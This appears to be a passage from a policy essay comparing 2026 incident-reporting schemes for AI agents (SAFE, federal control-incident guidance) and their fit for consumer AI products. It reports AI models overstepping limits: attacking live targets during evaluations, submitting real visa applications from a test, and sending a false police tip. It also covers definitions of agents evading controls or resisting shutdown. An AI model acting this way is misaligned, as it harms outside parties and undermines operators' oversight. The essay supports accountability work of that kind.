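| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Incident reporting and independent audits | Revised, not enacted |

Robusto described the two 2024 bills as promising, but that Congress ended without passing either. The June 2026 bill comes closest to including near-misses, as GovAI wanted. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covered its introduction, and InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), a Ukrainian account, gives more detail. The bill would require developers to report when a model tried to get around controls or resist being shut down, and violations would carry fines of up to $2 million. The FRONTIER Act, described in *Congress moves at tech pace*, also focuses on advanced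 models. Neither bill is designed to collect reports of bad dosage advice from a small company's chatbot.

A few large developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to privately share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they use the agreement. It is limited to national security and public safety, so it would not cover lessons about a toy or a recipe.

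Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) reported that federal officials have begun designing a way for AI labs to report incidents. SAFE, a new industry scheme for AI agents, offers no formal safe harbour, according to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*. Outside the United States, Shaffer Shane urged Britain in 2024, in *AI incident reporting*, to fill what he called a concerning gap in its regulation. In August 2026, Gleb Tsipursky argued for an Australian near-miss register in Independent Australia's *AI near misses*. He wants it to show who noticed a problem, who acted and whether the fix worked, which is a better test of a reporting system than the number of reports it receives.

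No government appears to have tried a confidential near-miss scheme for consumer AI vendors. A university or a standards body could run a small one without waiting for a new law, by recruiting perhaps 50 vendors, removing their names from the reports and publishing a short monthly bulletin. The scheme could not promise protection from the courts, so vendors would probably hold back their worst cases. But after a year, the organisers would know how many vendors had reported anything and how many had changed a product because of another vendor's report, neither of which is known now.

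## Two reporting schemes of 2026 for AI agents

Two schemes from 2026 invite companies to report near-misses involving AI agents. An agent acts on its own towards a goal, for example by running code or filling in online forms, while a chatbot only answers. An industry alliance proposed the first scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), in August. Three US agencies published the second, a set of voluntary practices, in October. Neither scheme fits a recipe bot or a talking bear well, but consumer vendors could borrow parts of both.

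### How SAFE would work

The chipmaker Nvidia initiated the Open Secure AI Alliance, which launched on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. On 31 July Anthropic described a similar failure, in which three of its models had attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One attack had spread to a real cybersecurity company. By 4 August the alliance had grown from about two dozen members to more than 120, including BlackRock, Intel and Visa, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

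The draft of SAFE came out for public comment that day, announced in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting, and one of these companies had just been the victim of the kind of event SAFE would cover.

Companies would join SAFE voluntarily, but members would then have to report three kinds of incident, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*:

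- An AI system accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report "certain near misses", but neither the announcement nor the press coverage specified which ones. A likely example is an agent that tries a stolen password on another company's server and fails because the password has expired.

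The draft provides that believing an environment was simulated "does not remove the duty to report it". This is relevant to both July disclosures, in which the models were supposed to be in a test. More generally, the draft states: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

The deadlines run in stages, as Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe them:

| Deadline | What the member does |
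|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provides an update on the repair |

The 30-day public report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company that expects a lawsuit could presumably cite a legal constraint easily. The public report also makes SAFE less confidential than ASRS, the aviation scheme its drafters used as a model, because a company that publishes a factual account of its own failure can hardly remain anonymous. For serious incidents, confidentiality would mostly keep the details private and delay disclosure of the rest by a month. A near-miss with no outside victim might never lead to a public report,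 so the confidential report might be the only record.

Members would also preserve evidence, including prompts, a trace of what the agent did, the tools it used, and its permissions and credentials. Nvidia executive Justin Boitano compared the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it can capture everything the agent does. SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across companies and review the whole system around the model, including its safeguards, monitoring, staff and suppliers. Where appropriate, they could publish tests, detection rules and model configurations for others to use.

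### Criticisms of SAFE

Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who once reported himself to ASRS, agrees that AI companies need somewhere safe to describe their failures. But pilots report to a public body with no commercial stake. In his CircleID essay, he objects that the draft gives no such role to any international public institution. Governments and standards bodies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". He compares SAFE to the management of internet domain names, which the US government began handing to a private-led organisation after 1998. The organisation worked, but by his account it took almost twenty years to gain international legitimacy. He expects the same problem with SAFE, because whoever runs the pilot phase will decide what counts as an incident.

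The alliance has met part of this objection. The draft calls for independent governance that no single vendor controls, and on 2 September the alliance moved under the Linux Foundation. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, had found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed the group, and thought the move would make it easier for others to contribute. The move reduces Nvidia's influence, but the reports would still go to a body made up largely of companies. An industry body cannot fine a vendor, which is an advantage for a nervous one, but its members may include the vendor's competitors, customers and suppliers.

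Accascina also fears that the lessons will stay inside the membership, and that companies outside it will repeat mistakes members already understand. He wants SAFE to follow ASRS in keeping reports confidential but making the lessons public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that somebody other than the reporting company can review. The company could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but would not decide alone whether publication was safe. The drafters plan to publish some findings, so the disagreement is about who has to justify an exception. A small toy maker that never joins could learn only from what SAFE publishes, so the default would determine whether SAFE is useful to it.

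A more immediate problem is that SAFE has no safe harbour: Axios reported that it offers no formal protection to companies that disclose damaging details. According to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, the draft leaves regulators and affected parties with all their legal rights, so an injured person's lawyer could demand the records that a member had preserved for SAFE. According to a second TinyFish post, removing identifying details was, as of August, a design principle with no working procedure.

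The alliance is relying instead on security teams' long-standing habit of exchanging information about attackers. Julien Soriano, an Nvidia security executive, told Axios around the time of the launch that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. No member had yet had to hand over an embarrassing report, so his remark is weak evidence of what members will do. When a reader asked Accascina what SAFE could offer companies without immunity, he replied that, at a basic level, it would provide a common system of record. That would benefit everyone who reads the record, but it gives the company that files a report little in return.

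OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance in early August, although failures at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the proposal. Cybersecurity Dive said it was unclear how widely the guidelines would be adopted. Members that use the three companies' models could report what the models did, but could not explain how training had contributed to that behavior.

SAFE seems to have remained a draft since then. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists it as the current request for comments, and a Linux Foundation newsletter (2026) did not include it among November's biggest announcements. There is no public sign that SAFE has accepted a report.

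### The October guidance

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the federal scheme, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, on 16 October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI.

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that it especially concerns models that are not yet released or that run with reduced safeguards.

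The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

These definitions do not depend on harm. Suppose an operator allows an agent to read one folder:

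| What the agent does | In the agencies' terms | By harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to open a second folder, and the system refuses | Control near-miss | Near-miss, if the folder's contents could have hurt someone |
| Opens the second folder and does nothing with it | Control incident, if significant | Near-miss |
| Emails the contents to a stranger, who misuses them | Control incident | Incident |

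The middle row matters most because it counts as a full incident an event that most AI laws would ignore, since nobody was hurt. The near-miss category covers events at an even earlier stage. The agencies can set the thresholds this early because the operator has set a boundary in advance, and crossing it usually leaves a trace in the logs.

The guidance advises organisations to decide beforehand what counts as a near-miss and how to judge its severity, although the agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work. It also advises them to open a channel for outsiders to report problems. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer writes that the guidance creates channels for sharing near-misses as well as incidents with the three agencies. Using them is voluntary. Like McGregor, he warns that a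 candid report could become evidence against the company that wrote it.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies do include coordination with affected parties, but the practice is voluntary, so the guidance does not require companies to tell victims about an incident.

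A stricter process may follow. In October the White House's AI task force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way to report them. According to Hoefer, the task force is looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards through prompts). These cover a wider range than the control incidents in the guidance, but still mostly concern security.

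### Visa applications and a false police tip

Anthropic's October disclosure shows both the value and the limits of voluntary reporting. The company had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, along with other unintended actions by its models.

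Hoefer observes that this looks like a control incident in the agencies' terms, because the model moved from a practice environment into a live government process without being told to. In terms of harm, it was a near-miss, or at most a small nuisance to whoever had to discard the applications. It is less clear that SAFE's rules would cover it, because anyone may open a public web form, and a lawyer could argue that the model had not accessed the State Department's system without authorisation. The rule about simulated environments would at least prevent a member from arguing that the form was meant to be a copy.

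In one of the other actions, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. Police criticised a delay of roughly two months.

Most of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. Detection took between about seven and thirteen weeks, depending on the exact dates, and notification took less than three more. If SAFE's deadlines run from discovery, as such deadlines commonly do, they would have shortened only the time to notification. Late detection can also let a model repeat a near-miss before its developer can learn from the first one. This apparently happened with the visa applications, as nobody noticed those in May soon enough to prevent those in August.

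Even so, Anthropic's report discloses much more than consumer vendors usually have. Anthropic admitted to events that the public might never have learned about, and gave enough detail for another developer to check whether its own agents look for a live website when a practice page fails. But one voluntary report from a large company under close government attention is poor evidence of what a company with six employees would do.

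### A painkiller, a bear and a shopping assistant

In the earlier example, a chatbot forgot a father's cold remedy and approved a double dose of paracetamol, which a pharmacist then caught. None of SAFE's three mandatory categories applies, because the chatbot did not enter anyone's system, expose secrets or probe a target. The "certain near misses" might be wider, since the alliance also mentions operational failures in general, but a vendor could not tell from this that it had to report the incident.

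The federal definition excludes the case for a different reason. The chatbot gave a bad answer to a user's question about a dose, but answering was its task, and it did not escape a limit on that task or evade human oversight. A chatbot with no tools also may not count as an agent, because the agencies describe agents as systems that carry out actions.

Kumma, the talking bear that discussed sex with adult testers, comes slightly closer to meeting the agencies' definition, which includes "implicit" policies. A toy maker's implicit policy is surely that its bear should not discuss sex. The bear also introduced new sexual topics unprompted, which could count as uninstructed. But the guidance excludes actions that an adversarial source directs, and FoloToy could have described the researchers as adversarial because they raised the subject first. The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to find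 out what agents do when nobody provokes them. Applied to consumer products, it would remove many of the near-misses on the public record, since testers looking for trouble found most of them.

If a toy's software sent a child's recordings to a stranger, SAFE would probably require a report, because the system had breached confidential information. If a shopping assistant bought a garden shed that its owner had only asked it to price, that could be a control incident, since the agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example.

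| Event | SAFE | October guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot approves a double dose | Probably not | No |
| Bear discusses sex with a tester | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Toy sends a child's recordings to a stranger | Probably | Possibly |
| Shopping assistant buys something unasked | Unclear | Possibly |

Both schemes therefore distinguish more sharply between action and speech than between industrial and consumer products. As vendors let household assistants spend money and send messages, more consumer near-misses will fall under the definitions, but harmful advice will still be excluded, however many people receive it.

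NIST has at least discussed a wider scope. More than 400 people attended a May 2026 workshop on managing AI incidents, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a report that covers attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The painkiller answer was plainly a malfunction. The report's topics for future work include sharing information about incidents and clarifying how responsibility is divided among developers, deployers and users. A vendor with a rented model would need both. The October guidance is narrower but so far more concrete.

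### What consumer vendors could borrow

SAFE's staged deadlines would transfer well, because they let a company send a short notice before it understands the cause. If they had applied to Kumma from 13 November 2025, when PIRG published its findings, FoloToy would have had to file a confidential report by 19 November, a public account by 13 December and an update on the repair by 11 February 2026. FoloToy put a bear back on sale after about a week, so it should have had something to write well before 13 December. Other toy makers would then have had months to use the account before PIRG tested their products in 2026.

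The rule about intent could carry over to a consumer scheme with one change. Pak'nSave's owner attributed the bleach recipe to people who used the meal-bot inappropriately. A consumer scheme could require vendors to report a bad answer even when misuse may explain it. Reports of tests would need a label so that nobody used them to estimate how often ordinary users receive such answers.

Early notice to the people affected is also worth copying, particularly since the earlier proposals for confidential reporting gave it little attention. The painkiller company could search its logs for other users whose medicines had dropped out of the summary and warn them. This is harder for a toy maker that sold its bears through a shop and doesn't know who owns them, but it could show a warning in the bear's app.

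Small vendors would probably gain most from the reusable tests. A company needs an engineer with time to read a written account of Kumma's failure, but one without that time or much expertise could still use a script that holds a 40-minute conversation with a toy and flags any mention of matches. SAFE's reviewers would also look beyond the model, which matters because the fault in the painkiller case was in the vendor's own summaries.

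Other parts of the schemes work because they deal with security. An agent either had permission to enter a server or it didn't, and the logs are often enough to establish which. Bad advice has no such boundary, so the designers of a consumer scheme would have to define one for each type of product, such as any dose above the licensed maximum or any sexual content from a toy. Their definitions would miss any problem they had not thought of.

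Detection also differs, because a company that an agent breaks into may notice the intrusion itself. According to the reader who questioned Accascina, Hugging Face detected and contained OpenAI's intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed it. The risk that the victim will discover an incident gives the developer a reason to report it first. Developers rarely face that risk when an AI gives a bad answer to a chatbot user or a small child.

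The evidence in a consumer scheme would also be more sensitive. Anthropic could preserve a full trace of a model filling in forms in a test without keeping much about any private person. A similar trace from a companion app is a user's conversation about their marriage or medication, and from a toy it is a recording of a child. A consumer scheme would need to collect shorter extracts, delete them sooner and set stricter rules on who may read them. It would also need to send its reports to a different recipient, because the NSA's expertise is in intrusions. The Consumer Product Safety Commission is a more natural recipient for a report about a toy.

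Willingness to share may be the hardest part to transfer. Companies that exchange information about attackers have a common enemy, and a company that was attacked can present itself as a victim. A vendor whose chatbot gave dangerous medical advice can't blame an attacker and may fear product liability. Nvidia's executives may be right that security teams will report to SAFE even though it offers no legal protection. Consumer vendors have much less reason to report, so a scheme for them would probably need to offer that protection.
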